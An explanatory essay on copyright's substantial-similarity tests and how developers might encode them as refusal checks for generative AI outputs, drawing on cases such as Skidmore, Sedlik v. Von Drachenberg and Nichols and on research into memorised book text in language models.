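# Turning copyright's similarity standards into targets a machine can check

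## What copyright forbids and what a machine would have to check

Copyright gives authors the legal right to control copying of their original works, such as novels, songs, photographs and films. In the United States, the right arises when an author fixes a work in some lasting form, and it covers reproducing the work, distributing it and preparing new works derived from it. Copyright protects only the way a book expresses its ideas and facts, not the ideas and facts themselves.

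A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or music after training on many existing examples, often copyrighted ones. Most outputs don't closely resemble any single example, but some do, and occasionally a model repeats a passage word for word. US law forbids copying that makes a new work "substantially similar" to the protected expression in an older one, and courts decide what that means case by case, by comparing the two works. A developer who wants a model to meet the same standard has to define it in advance, in code, for outputs nobody has read yet. Developers have a practical reason to try, because courts deciding whether training was fair use (a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying) will probably ask whether guardrails keep a model from disclosing expressive content, according to the law firm Jones Day's note *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative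 AI Training* (2025).

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out the law in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The trustee for the late guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". To win, the trustee had to show that he owned a valid copyright and that the band had copied protected aspects of "Taurus". The court split the copying requirement into copying in fact, meaning that the defendant drew on the earlier work, and unlawful appropriation, meaning that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. Lawyers often use "substantial similarity" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

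A copyright's validity is rarely hard to prove, since a work needs only a little creativity. Copying in fact is harder to prove, because independent creation is a complete defence. If two songwriters arrive at the same melody and neither has heard the other's, neither infringes. Plaintiffs seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually rely on circumstantial evidence, showing that the defendant had access to the work (a reasonable opportunity to see or hear it) and that the similarities suggest copying rather than coincidence or a common source. Unprotected material counts at this stage, so a factual mistake that appears in both works is good evidence of copying even though nobody owns facts.

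In the Led Zeppelin case, the guitarist Jimmy Page testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the song. The jury found access, but the claim failed because it also found that the original elements of "Taurus" were not similar to "Stairway to Heaven". On appeal, the trustee argued that strong proof of access should lower the amount of similarity required, a rule the Ninth Circuit had applied for years. The court abandoned that rule, holding that access can help prove copying but not substantial similarity. It added that access means less and less when almost anything is available on demand. The same reasoning bears on a model whose training data include the novel in question, because access is then hardly in dispute and the argument moves to similarity.

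The Ninth Circuit's *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (2026) clarifies what similarity has to consist of. The heirs of a journalist who wrote a 1983 magazine article about the US Navy's fighter school sued over the film *Top Gun: Maverick*. The court rejected their claim "because what is protected is not similar, and what is similar is not protected." Article and film both follow pilots through demanding training at an elite school and then into deployment. But the school is real, and the remaining parallels appeared only when the plaintiffs described both works in very general terms. The article's vivid phrasing was protected, but none of it appeared in the film.

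Judges and juries share the decision. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge can compare the protected elements objectively before trial and end the case if they are too different, as happened to the article's heirs. The jury, or a judge sitting without one, assesses an ordinary observer's overall impression, and the plaintiff must pass both tests. Judges elsewhere can also dismiss a weak claim without a jury. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York federal judge dismissed an artist's claim that a publisher had used AI to derive book covers from his work, because he had not shown substantial similarity.

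The Ninth Circuit may change its test. A larger panel of the court has reheard *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, a photographer's suit over a tattoo of Miles Davis. IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), a notice from an institute at the University of Akron, describes the ordinary-observer step as the controversial one. The photographer's lawyer urged the judges to abolish that step, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. Other courts use different tests, none of which gives a fixed answer.

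These elements pose very different problems for a programmer. Ownership is mostly a matter of records. Whether there was copying in fact depends on how the second work was made, which comparing the two finished texts can suggest but not establish. Appropriation requires judging how much similarity, and in which parts, is too much.

### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens that actually came next in the training text more likely. This mostly produces general patterns of language, but for some passages, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand, the weights come to favour one exact continuation at every step. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions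 about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a passage if its weights hold the passage in some form, even if no prompt ever brings it out. Extraction means that the model actually produces the passage in its output.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this book by book. They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is a product:

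p = Pr(t₅₁ | t₁…t₅₀) × Pr(t₅₂ | t₁…t₅₁) × … × Pr(t₁₀₀ | t₁…t₉₉)

Because p is the product of so many probabilities, it would be only about 0.5% even if the model gave each correct token a 90% chance. The researchers counted a passage as extracted when p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts.

Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had memorised little of most books, but there were large exceptions. In Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, passages with p of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. Starting from the first few words of the first chapter, the researchers obtained a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage at these levels stayed below 0.4% in every model. An average over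 a whole training set hides these differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sampled passages from the book collection at issue, despite having memorised nearly all of one book.

Commercial chatbots also memorise a lot of copyrighted text, as Cooper notes. Their later training makes them less likely to output it in standard tests, but adversarial prompts and further training can make them output it again.

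### Where a check can sit

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes generative AI as a supply chain of eight stages, from making creative works to generating outputs and later adjusting the model. The choices made at each stage have legal consequences. Five places along the chain matter for someone trying to control outputs.

Developers can intervene first in the training data by leaving a work out, but datasets scraped from the web often lack good records of their sources, and popular passages survive in other people's quotations. Developers can also change the training objective to penalise verbatim repetition, or use human ratings of the model's answers to reward it for declining to reproduce a work. Such training makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out in any particular output, and if the weights are public, anyone can undo the effect with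 further training.

Checking the prompt takes little compute, but it happens before there is any output to examine, so it can miss a prompt that leads to a close resemblance. A short version of the same article from GenLaw, a research centre that two of the article's authors co-founded, shows an image of a stubbled archaeologist in a brown jacket who looks a lot like Indiana Jones. The prompt had not mentioned the name or those features. During generation, software can alter the probabilities token by token, for instance by ruling out a word that would extend a long match with a known book. After generation, a filter can compare the finished output with a library of protected works before the user receives it. This check can use the most information, but it requires the library and works only where the developer runs the system, since people who download a model need not install the filter.

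### The refusal target and its two errors

Wherever it runs, such a check needs a refusal target, which is a computable condition on a prompt or output that determines when a model must decline, block or rewrite. The target can be written as a function that takes a prompt x, an output y and a set R of protected works used for comparison, and returns a score s(x, y, R). The system refuses when the score reaches a threshold τ. A prompt filter must compute the score without y, and a filter on finished text may ignore x.

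The function can err by blocking a lawful output (a false refusal) or by allowing an unlawful one (a missed infringement). If the score stays the same, lowering τ can reduce missed infringements only by adding false refusals, so reducing both requires a better score.

A target is machine-checkable only if a computer can run it, its designer has stated its inputs, it gives the same answer each time on the same inputs, and there is a way to measure how often it errs.

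Stating a test's inputs takes some care, because the designer has to choose whether to subtract the prompt from the output. Cooper gives the example of a user who types out the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book and tells a chatbot to repeat it. If the chatbot complies, the sentence appears in its output, but this is no evidence of memorisation because the words were in the prompt. A test that subtracts the prompt and a test that ignores it would give different results here.

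A check should give the same verdict on the same output every time, even if the model answers one prompt with ten different stories. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects non-determinism in machine learning with the law's concern about arbitrary decisions. The extraction test does well on repeatability because it computes p exactly in a single pass through the model, without sampling.

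The test's error can also be measured. Cooper and colleagues ran negative controls, which are trials where the right answer is known to be no, on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing reached the threshold. The control matters because a short phrase such as "two cups on the table" can turn up by chance in any competent English prose. For the same reason, researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, before they call it extraction.

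But that figure marks the point where coincidence stops being a plausible explanation, not the point where infringement begins. In a test on a recent work of nonfiction, Phi 4, a model whose training had not included whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only famous quotations, one of them from the King James Bible. The test was correct to count the verse as memorised, but refusing to print it for that reason would be a mistake, at least in the United States, where the text is in the public domain.

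Error is much harder to measure when a program must detect infringement, because a negative control would require outputs whose legal status is already certain. According to GenLaw, substantial similarity is ultimately a jury question, no simple formula captures it across works and genres, and it is impossible to foresee how jurors would react to every variation. Clear cases can still serve as test items, but a program's results on them are weak evidence of its accuracy on unclear ones.

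### Three stories about a school for wizards

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a story about an orphan who attends a school for wizards, and we compare three possible outputs with a reference work, the first Harry Potter novel. Output A shares only the novel's premise and has its own characters, events and wording. Output B keeps the novel's characters under new names and follows its plot from beginning to end, but repeats none of its sentences. Output C reproduces a page of the novel.

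A is very probably lawful because it shares only an idea with the novel, which is also why the magazine writer's heirs lost. C is the clearest candidate for infringement, unless a defence such as fair use applies. B is the kind of case that GenLaw calls the hardest, in which an output resembles a protected work in some respects and differs from it in others.

A filter on the prompt can't distinguish the three outputs, because the prompt is the same. Word matching easily catches C if the novel is in the library, since a page is several times longer than 37 words, but it scores both A and B close to zero. To rank B above A, a program needs a measure of similarity in plot and character, and a threshold at which a shared idea becomes shared expression. Even a perfect measure wouldn't show where the text came from. If the system had never drawn on the novel, directly or at second hand, B would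 be an independent creation and lawful. Which of the three outputs can a program tell apart using the words, the story, the way the output was produced, or a prediction of what a jury would say?

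## Substantial similarity: several tests and no fixed answer

Output B, the story that keeps a novel's plot and characters but none of its sentences, would face a different test depending on where the novelist sued. Most federal appeals courts cover a region called a circuit, and they judge substantial similarity in different ways. The Supreme Court has never chosen among their tests. Lim and Volokh (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Profs. Daryl Lim and Eugene Volokh*, count five circuits that use an "ordinary observer" test, including the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and three that use the extrinsic and intrinsic tests, including the Ninth. The two law professors wrote in support of the *Top Gun* heirs, who have asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, but did not say which test is better.

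### The ordinary observer

The older test comes from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), in which the composer Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his songs. The first question for the Second Circuit was whether Porter had in fact copied, and experts could analyze the songs and testify on this. The second was whether Porter had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that he had wrongfully appropriated something of Arnstein's. Expert analysis was irrelevant to the second question because the judges wanted the response of the audience for popular songs, which they thought a jury should supply.

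The test therefore takes two complete works and an audience as inputs. Observers focus on what the works share and give little weight to the differences, because a plagiarist can't escape liability by pointing to the parts that are new.

But two works can look alike because of things nobody owns. Lim and Volokh's example is a pair of pictures of dolphins crossing underwater, which will resemble each other somewhat whoever makes them. When a work borrows from the public domain, courts following this approach apply a "more discerning" version of the test, in which only similarity in the protected elements counts. Yet the Second Circuit has warned judges not to split a work into components and compare only the protectable ones, because that would reduce almost any work to letters, colours and symbols. So an observer has to discount the unprotected elements without taking the work apart. People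 may be able to do this, at least roughly, but a programmer would have to choose a specific operation to implement the instruction, and could defend several choices.

Courts often tell observers to compare the works' "total concept and feel". In the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), Judge Anthony Johnstone traces the phrase to a 1970 case about greeting cards. Most of what the cards shared, such as common phrases, was free for anyone to use, but the defendant had taken an original combination of the words, their arrangement, the artwork and the way the artwork went with the words. The 1970 court used "total concept and feel" to express that point. Courts in the Second and Ninth Circuits now apply the phrase as a criterion in its own right.

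### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit created its own two-part test in 1977, when the creators of the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued McDonald's over its character Mayor McCheese. The extrinsic test originally looked for similar ideas, using criteria that a court could list and analyse, such as subject matter and setting. The intrinsic test looked for similar expression and depended on an ordinary person's response. The judges believed that the *Arnstein* court had done nearly the same thing. Lim and Volokh point out that the leading copyright treatises disagree, because the first step in *Arnstein* was to determine whether the defendant had copied, whereas the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test assumed copying and compared ideas.

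Over the next decade, judges kept adding to the list of extrinsic criteria. By 1990 the list covered almost everything concrete about a work, so in *Shaw v. Lindheim* the court redefined the extrinsic test as an objective comparison of expression and the intrinsic test as a subjective one. The court admitted that the intrinsic test was "virtually devoid of analysis".

This history complicates the use of old cases as training examples. A 1980 ruling that two works passed the extrinsic test meant that they shared ideas, but the same finding in 2000 meant that they shared expression.

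Today the extrinsic test requires the two works and a decision about which elements of the earlier one copyright protects. For a story, the elements to compare are plot, sequence of events, characters, dialogue, setting, pace, mood and theme. Experts may testify about these elements, and an original selection and arrangement of unprotected elements can also count. For the intrinsic test, the jury compares the same two works as wholes, without a list of elements or expert testimony, and answers yes or no.

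### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a Second Circuit case about software, set out a more explicit procedure. The court first describes the earlier program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code. At each level it removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, features dictated by efficiency, and material in the public domain. It then compares what remains with the other program.

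This test looks the most like an algorithm, because it has defined stages and each stage works on the results of the one before. But besides the two programs, it needs someone to make legal decisions about which levels of description to use and what to remove at each.

The procedure can also discard an original arrangement of ordinary parts, which is what the greeting card judges wanted to protect. Mark Lezama, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test* (2026), suggested the procedure as a possible replacement for the intrinsic test, but warned that a court that dissects a work can lose sight of such an arrangement.

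### How output B could win and lose

Suppose the novel is warm and funny, and output B follows it event by event in a bleak, clipped style. A judge applying the extrinsic test would set aside the orphan, the school and the wise headmaster as stock material, then compare the particular events, their order and the characters' individual traits and relationships. These match closely, so B would probably count as similar. A court that extended the *Altai* procedure from software to fiction would probably agree. But in the Ninth Circuit the jury would then consider total concept and feel, and jurors who found one book comforting and the other grim could decide that the two feel different. The novelist would then lose, because a plaintiff there has to pass both tests.

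The result could also depend on how generally the judge describes the plot. If the judge describes it as a boy discovering his powers, making friends and confronting the man who killed his parents, filtration may leave nothing to compare, and the case would end before reaching a jury. The same case would be more likely to reach a jury in a circuit that uses the ordinary observer test. Jurors would then compare the two books as wholes, and might well decide that B was an obvious copy.

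These are guesses about an invented story. Lim and Volokh concede that in real cases, too, it is hard to know whether another test would have changed the outcome. They argue only that the tests push decision-makers in different directions. Courts do not decide the same dispute under two tests and compare the results, so a developer can't learn from past judgments how often the tests would produce different outcomes.

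### The tattoo of Miles Davis

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed Miles Davis making a "Shh!" gesture in dim light against a black background. Sedlik positioned Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, selected the clothes and jewellery, directed his facial expression, and chose the lighting and camera position.

In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, better known as Kat Von D, offered a friend a free tattoo of Davis, and he sent her Sedlik's photograph to work from. She traced it to make a stencil, applied the stencil to his arm, and did nearly all the shading freehand with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop said on social media that the tattoo was "100% exactly the same as the reference".

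Sedlik sued over the tattoo, the preliminary sketch and several social media posts. At the trial in January 2024, the jurors examined the tattoo in person on the friend's arm. They found that six works, including the tattoo and the sketch, were not substantially similar to the photograph. Four other posts showed the photograph itself in the background. Von Drachenberg conceded that these were similar, but the jury found that they were fair use.

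The verdict is hard to explain, but Von Drachenberg gave the jurors some possible reasons for it. She testified that she had added shading and texture to the face and reworked the hair to suggest movement. She had also left out the black background, the clothing and the photographer's reflection in Davis's eyes. Perhaps the jurors thought these changes made the tattoo feel different, or perhaps they decided that it shared only unprotected elements with the photograph, such as Davis's face. When the trial judge upheld the verdict, she inferred that the jurors had found only unprotected similarities under the extrinsic test, while the appeals panel treated the verdict as a finding under the intrinsic test. Sedlik's lawyer William Patry said on Law, disrupted, a podcast hosted by a colleague at his firm, that the verdict was a single yes or no covering both tests, so nobody knows which one the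 jury thought Sedlik had failed.

If a machine-learning engineer added the two images to a dataset, they would be labelled "not similar" with no reason given. A model trained on them could not learn whether the jurors had discounted the face, reacted to the change from paper to skin, or made a mistake. There is evidence of at least one mistake, because the jury also answered the fair use question for works it had already found not similar, against the form's instructions.

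### Why the judges affirmed a verdict they thought wrong

Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict on 2 January 2026. Sedlik made two main arguments. The first was that the trial judge should have ruled in his favour before trial, but the panel held that it could not review the judge's refusal after a full trial because the refusal had depended on disputed facts. The second was that no reasonable juror could have found the works dissimilar. To win on the second, he had to show that the evidence allowed only one reasonable conclusion under both tests. Because of precedent, the panel was unwilling to second-guess a jury on the intrinsic test, so it did not consider the extrinsic test.

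IPKat's *Ninth Circuit dispensing with intrinsic copyright infringement test* (2026), a blog post, reports that the panel held the lower court had reached the correct conclusion, though two judges had concerns. "Concerns" understates their disagreement. Judges Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone both wrote that the tattoo was substantially similar to the photograph, and they would have found infringement if precedent had let them. So even an affirmed verdict is weak evidence of what judges consider the right answer.

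Wardlaw wanted the court to consider abolishing the intrinsic test. She argued that jurors should not compare "total concept" because copyright law expressly excludes concepts from protection, and that a work's feel may come from elements that nobody owns. She relied on a 1991 Supreme Court case about telephone directories, in which the justices separated the names and numbers, which anyone could copy, from any original selection or arrangement, without consulting an ordinary observer's impression. She also quoted another appeals court's worry that jurors would struggle to clear a defendant when 90% of one work copied the other, even if the copied part was free to use.

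Observers in those examples see too much similarity, but the tattoo suggests that they can also see too little, particularly across media. Someone with no training in photography or tattooing may miss likenesses that analysis would make obvious, or may find that a photograph and a tattoo almost never feel the same. Wardlaw proposed dropping the question of total concept and feel and concentrating on separating protected from unprotected elements.

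Johnstone called the intrinsic test "standardless". The jury's only specific guidance on it was to compare total concept and feel holistically, although the trial judge had told them earlier that copyright does not protect ideas. In Johnstone's view, "total concept and feel" once had legal content because it referred to an original combination of elements. He argued that this content moved into the extrinsic test when judges began comparing selection and arrangement there, which left the intrinsic test with only the jurors' impressions. He objected that a jury's job is to find facts rather than feelings.

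Johnstone also argued that the test favours defendants. A defendant can win before trial on the extrinsic test alone, but a plaintiff must also satisfy the intrinsic test, which judges almost never decide in a plaintiff's favour without a jury. He found only one published exception, involving two nearly identical works in the same medium. He cited Clark Asay's *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* (2022) for the view that this obstacle helps defendants.

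The imbalance continues after trial. A losing defendant can ask judges to filter out the unprotected elements under the extrinsic test, and judges threw out a verdict against the singer Katy Perry on that ground. A plaintiff who loses under the intrinsic test has no comparable remedy, and the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under that test.

If Johnstone is right, judges correct some mistaken findings of infringement but leave mistaken findings of non-infringement alone, so any model trained on Ninth Circuit outcomes would learn to find infringement too rarely. The size of this bias is unknown. Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks the test also helps some plaintiffs, because jurors can give them credit for concepts they don't own. He told Bloomberg Government that replacing the test would probably make more plaintiffs lose.

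### What might replace the test

Chief Judge Murguia's order (2026) in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* vacated the panel's opinion on 9 June, after a majority of the court's eligible active judges voted to rehear the case. The opinion is no longer precedent, but the older cases behind the intrinsic test still are. According to Law360, the larger panel heard the argument on 29 September. No decision had been reported by early December.

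According to the summary of the Law, disrupted episode *Major Change in Copyright Law?*, Patry would instead have judges first rule on which elements copyright protects. Jurors would then decide only whether the defendant had copied a material amount of them. Patry also wants juries to answer each question separately, so that an appeals court can see what they decided.

This would help a developer a lot. Rulings on protected elements would come with reasons, and appeals courts could correct them. Separate answers would show at which stage a claim had failed. But the threshold would be no clearer. When the podcast's host pressed him on what to tell jurors, Patry said they should decide whether the defendant's work contains, to a material degree, what the plaintiff expressed, but he had earlier explained that "substantial" simply means material. He doesn't regard this imprecision as a defect,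 since he thinks any test for creative work has to stay flexible and jury instructions should adapt it to each kind of work.

The film studios want to keep the intrinsic test. The Motion Picture Association, whose members appear in court both as copyright owners and as defendants, supports neither side in its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026). It argues that a tattoo of a photograph of a face is too unusual to justify changing the law for films, music and books, especially since the jurors, unlike the appeals judges, saw the actual tattoo. It adds that courts and businesses have relied on the framework for almost fifty years, and that Congress could have changed it.

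Its best argument is that audiences take in a work as a whole, so comparing separate elements can miss what they see. In the *Pufnstuf* case, dissecting the characters would have revealed many differences, but the jury found the combination of characters, costumes and settings similar, and the court considered how children would perceive it. A later case involved two Halloween masks of the man in the moon. One was youthful and carefree and the other careworn and fatherly, and the judges held that no reasonable jury could find their protected expression similar.

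The masks are a less helpful example than the association suggests. The judges decided that case for the defendant without a trial, the kind of early win that Johnstone says plaintiffs can hardly ever get. The *Pufnstuf* case is a stronger example, though a court could also protect an original combination under the current extrinsic test.

The association accepts that "total concept and feel" may conflict with the statute, and suggests replacing it with "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". It also points out that adopting the Second Circuit's approach would not solve the problem, because courts there use "total concept and feel" as well. The new wording would remove the reference to concepts, but it would not help a juror or a programmer decide how much similarity of effect is too much.

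### The tests applied to AI outputs

Courts have not created a separate similarity test for machines. In the dismissed claim over Hachette's book covers, the allegation that the publisher had used AI was relevant to whether it had copied the artist's work, but not to whether the covers were substantially similar to it. Likewise, Von Drachenberg's tracing proved that she had copied the photograph, but not that the tattoo was substantially similar to it.

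A case closer to output B had the opposite result at the same early stage. In October 2025 Sidney Stein, also a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims over text ChatGPT had produced. The examples included a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*. Stein concluded that a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the book because it reproduced the plot, characters and themes. He did not decide whether the summary infringed, and he left fair use for later. Still, a developer can't assume an output is safe just because it repeats no sentences from the original.

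### The European comparison

The Court of Justice of the European Union puts less weight on overall impression. In *Mio* and *konektra*, two furniture disputes it decided together in December 2025, it held that infringement depends on whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, and that making the same overall impression is not enough.

Under this approach, Sedlik could have pointed to the arrangement of the fingers, the lighting and the camera angle, and a court would have considered whether each was recognisable in the tattoo. A difference in mood would probably have mattered less. For output B, a court would look for the novelist's own creative choices in the plot and characters.

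This is close to what Wardlaw proposed, and it suits a program better than a comparison of feelings, because the program could check a list of elements one by one. But somebody still has to decide which elements are creative, and somebody has to recognise them. A fan of the novel would recognise much more of it in output B than a reader who had only heard of the book.

### Would more data settle the question?

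With enough past cases or survey responses, a developer might be able to predict how a court would treat output B, but that depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

Some of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which test will apply. More data can't remove it, because the answer depends on where the plaintiff sues and what higher courts do next. The Supreme Court could end the disagreement between circuits with one ruling, but Lim and Volokh note that the extrinsic and intrinsic tests would remain the law in the Fourth and Eighth Circuits even if the Ninth Circuit abandoned them. A developer could try to model each test separately and refuse any output that infringes under any of them. That would reduce missed infringements, but users everywhere would lose outputs that are lawful in most of the country.

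Who applies the test also matters. Researchers could improve predictions somewhat by recording whether a judge or a jury decided each case, at what stage and with what result. Comparing success rates before judges and juries would be misleading, because judges dispose of many clear cases before trial and juries see mostly what is left. A fairer comparison would give the same pairs of works to judges and to mock jurors. Even then, the judges would give reasons and the jurors might give only a verdict, unless the researchers asked the jurors separate questions of the kind Patry recommends.

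The hardest part to remove is the variation in what observers feel. Suppose researchers show output B and the novel to n randomly chosen people, and a fraction q of them call the two substantially similar. The standard error of that estimate, which is its typical distance from the result for the whole population, is

√(q(1 − q) / n)

If half the people surveyed say yes, the standard error is five percentage points with 100 people and half a point with 10,000. The larger survey shows more precisely that people are evenly divided, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement, and a jury drawn from the same population could still go either way.

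A survey can also measure the wrong thing. If people call the books similar because both have a school for wizards, asking more people will give a more exact figure for a reaction that legally should not count. People may also overlook a plot that was copied whole because the style or medium has changed. To avoid both errors, the researchers would have to tell people which parts of the novel to disregard before asking them to compare the works.

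## Idea and expression: where the line falls

Someone has to decide which parts of a novel are ideas and which are expression before researchers can tell people which parts to disregard. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form an author describes it. Processes and systems matter mainly for software and technical writing. The important word for novels and pictures is "idea", which the Act does not define.

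Lemley (2024) explains in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that the idea-expression rule lets people learn from a work and reuse its ideas. The Supreme Court relies on this rule, along with fair use, to reconcile copyright with the constitutional right to free speech. So a filter that refused outputs because they shared ideas with protected works would block material that the law is meant to leave free.

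### Learned Hand's series of abstractions

Judge Learned Hand made the best-known attempt to describe the line in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (2d Cir. 1930). Anne Nichols had sued over the film *The Cohens and the Kellys*, claiming it copied her play *Abie's Irish Rose*. In both, a Jewish and an Irish Catholic family oppose a marriage between their children and are finally reconciled. Hand reasoned that copyright can't protect only the exact words, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But anyone can describe a play more and more generally by leaving out details of what happens, until only a statement of its subject remains. Protection has to stop at some level of generality, or the playwright would own ideas. Hand did not say which level: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." He ruled for the film studio, partly because the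 characters the two works shared were too undeveloped to protect.

Mooney (2025), in *Once Upon an Infringer*, tries to turn Hand's passage into a procedure, using the methods of folklorists who index tales by their recurring parts. Her levels run from the literal text, through the smallest elements with a role in the story (such as the tree on the grave of Cinderella's mother) and familiar motifs, to the broad plot and the theme. When she applies them to *Nichols*, the two works have exactly the same broad plot but different details. In the play, the son passes off his Irish wife as Jewish, and the fathers meet again at Christmas when both bring gifts for the couple's twins. In the film, the Jewish family inherits money that belongs to the Irish family, and a lawyer blackmails the father. Mooney discards any smallest elements that are commonplace and everything more general than that level,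 and reaches the same result as Hand.

Mooney's method makes a court's reasoning easier to check, but she concedes that the smallest elements are hard to define precisely and that the final comparison remains subjective.

### A ladder for the wizard novel

The same approach works for the first Harry Potter novel and the three outputs. Output A shares only the novel's premise, B follows its plot and characters in new words, and C reproduces one page of it.

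| Level | The novel at that level | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The sentences themselves | No | No | Yes, for one page |
| Scenes | The boy sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs, and his uncle destroys the letters inviting him to the school | No | Yes | Only those on the page |
| Sequence of events | He makes two close friends, suspects the wrong teacher of plotting to steal a stone that gives immortality, and gets past a series of magical traps to protect it | No | Yes | No |
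| Outline | An orphan discovers his powers, makes friends and confronts the man who killed his parents | No | Yes | No |
| Premise | An orphan attends a school for wizards | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Theme | Love is stronger than the desire for power | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |

C copies protected expression wherever the line falls, because even the narrowest copyright in a novel covers its wording. A copies none as long as protection stops before the premise. B copies protected expression only if protection extends to scenes and their order. Hand's remark about trivial changes suggests that it does, at least when the copying is as thorough as B's.

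A programmer might therefore have a program find the most specific level at which two works match, and refuse the output if that level is more specific than the outline. But people choose how to divide the levels. Someone else could add one between the outline and the sequence of events, and opposing lawyers could describe the same scene so that it falls at different levels. Works that match at one level can also differ at a more general one. In Mooney's analysis, the play and the film share a broad plot, but the play is about religion and the film is about greed and class.

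### Why no single level suits every work

In *Baker v. Selden* (1880), the copyright owner of a bookkeeping book sued a rival whose books taught a similar method with similar ruled forms. The forms were specific, down to their columns and headings, but people needed forms like them to use the method. The Supreme Court held that the author had given the method to the public by publishing it without a patent. A rule that protected everything below a certain level of generality would have covered the forms and so given their copyright owner control of the method.

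Facts cause the same problem, because they can be very specific and still not be protected by copyright. The entries in a telephone directory are one example. In the *Top Gun* case, the court treated the real fighter school and its training in much the same way.

In some works, copyright protects only the wording. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, for copying headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judges' opinions. The trial judge compared 2,830 questions that Ross had used as training data with the corresponding headnotes and opinions, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. He found substantial similarity where a question closely followed the language of the headnote but not that of the opinion. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third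 Circuit has since ruled against Ross too, while stressing that the dispute did not concern generative AI.

The judge's comparison suits headnotes, because the opinion shows what the headnote's author could not own. But for novels, a test of wording alone would let output B through. A refusal target therefore needs to depend on the kind of work it protects. It probably also needs a different threshold for each work, because an unusual plot contains more original material than a conventional one.

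### A character in a new plot

Characters can be protected in their own right, which the ladder above doesn't account for. If a chatbot wrote about the novel's hero at forty, in a story with entirely new events, that ladder would place the story close to output A, because it matches none of the novel's scenes and no part of its sequence. Characters therefore need a separate ladder, running from an author's exact description, through a person's particular history, habits and relationships, up to a general type such as "an orphan with magical powers". The lovers and fathers in *Nichols* were little more than general types, near the top of that ladder.

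The authors suing OpenAI complained about outputs of this kind. According to MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI*, they alleged that ChatGPT had outlined a prequel to George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, called "A Dawn of Direwolves", using his existing characters. In the October 2025 ruling described in the last section, Judge Stein decided that a jury could find an outline for a sequel substantially similar to Martin's work. He relied on setting and plot as well as characters, so the ruling doesn't show that characters alone would have been enough.

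Copyright doesn't protect names by themselves. A check that matches only names would miss output B, which renames everyone, and would wrongly block a book review that discusses the hero.

### An artist's style

In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the result. The new model's images had different compositions from hers but looked strikingly like her work. People often dismiss complaints about such models by saying nobody can copyright a style.

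In *Elements of Style*, Sobel (2024) argues that this slogan is either meaningless or wrong. Some styles are free for everyone to use, and a court has rejected one plaintiff's claim to own the anime style. But "style" can also mean a combination of many particular choices, each free to use, that together amount to protected expression. The greeting-card case was decided on such a combination. Sobel adds that courts have sometimes found protected expression in several works taken together. He describes what courts have done without endorsing it.

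His first point is well supported, but it is less certain how far courts will combine works. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) summarises a recent decision in which a novelist wanted the court to treat all her unfinished drafts as a single work. The court considered several earlier drafts together because they followed a common story template, but it analysed a later, very different draft separately because it found no support in the Copyright Act or earlier cases for combining them all. The decision doesn't refute Sobel, since drafts of one novel differ from a career's worth of finished illustrations, but an illustrator in Mengert's position can't count on a court combining her pictures.

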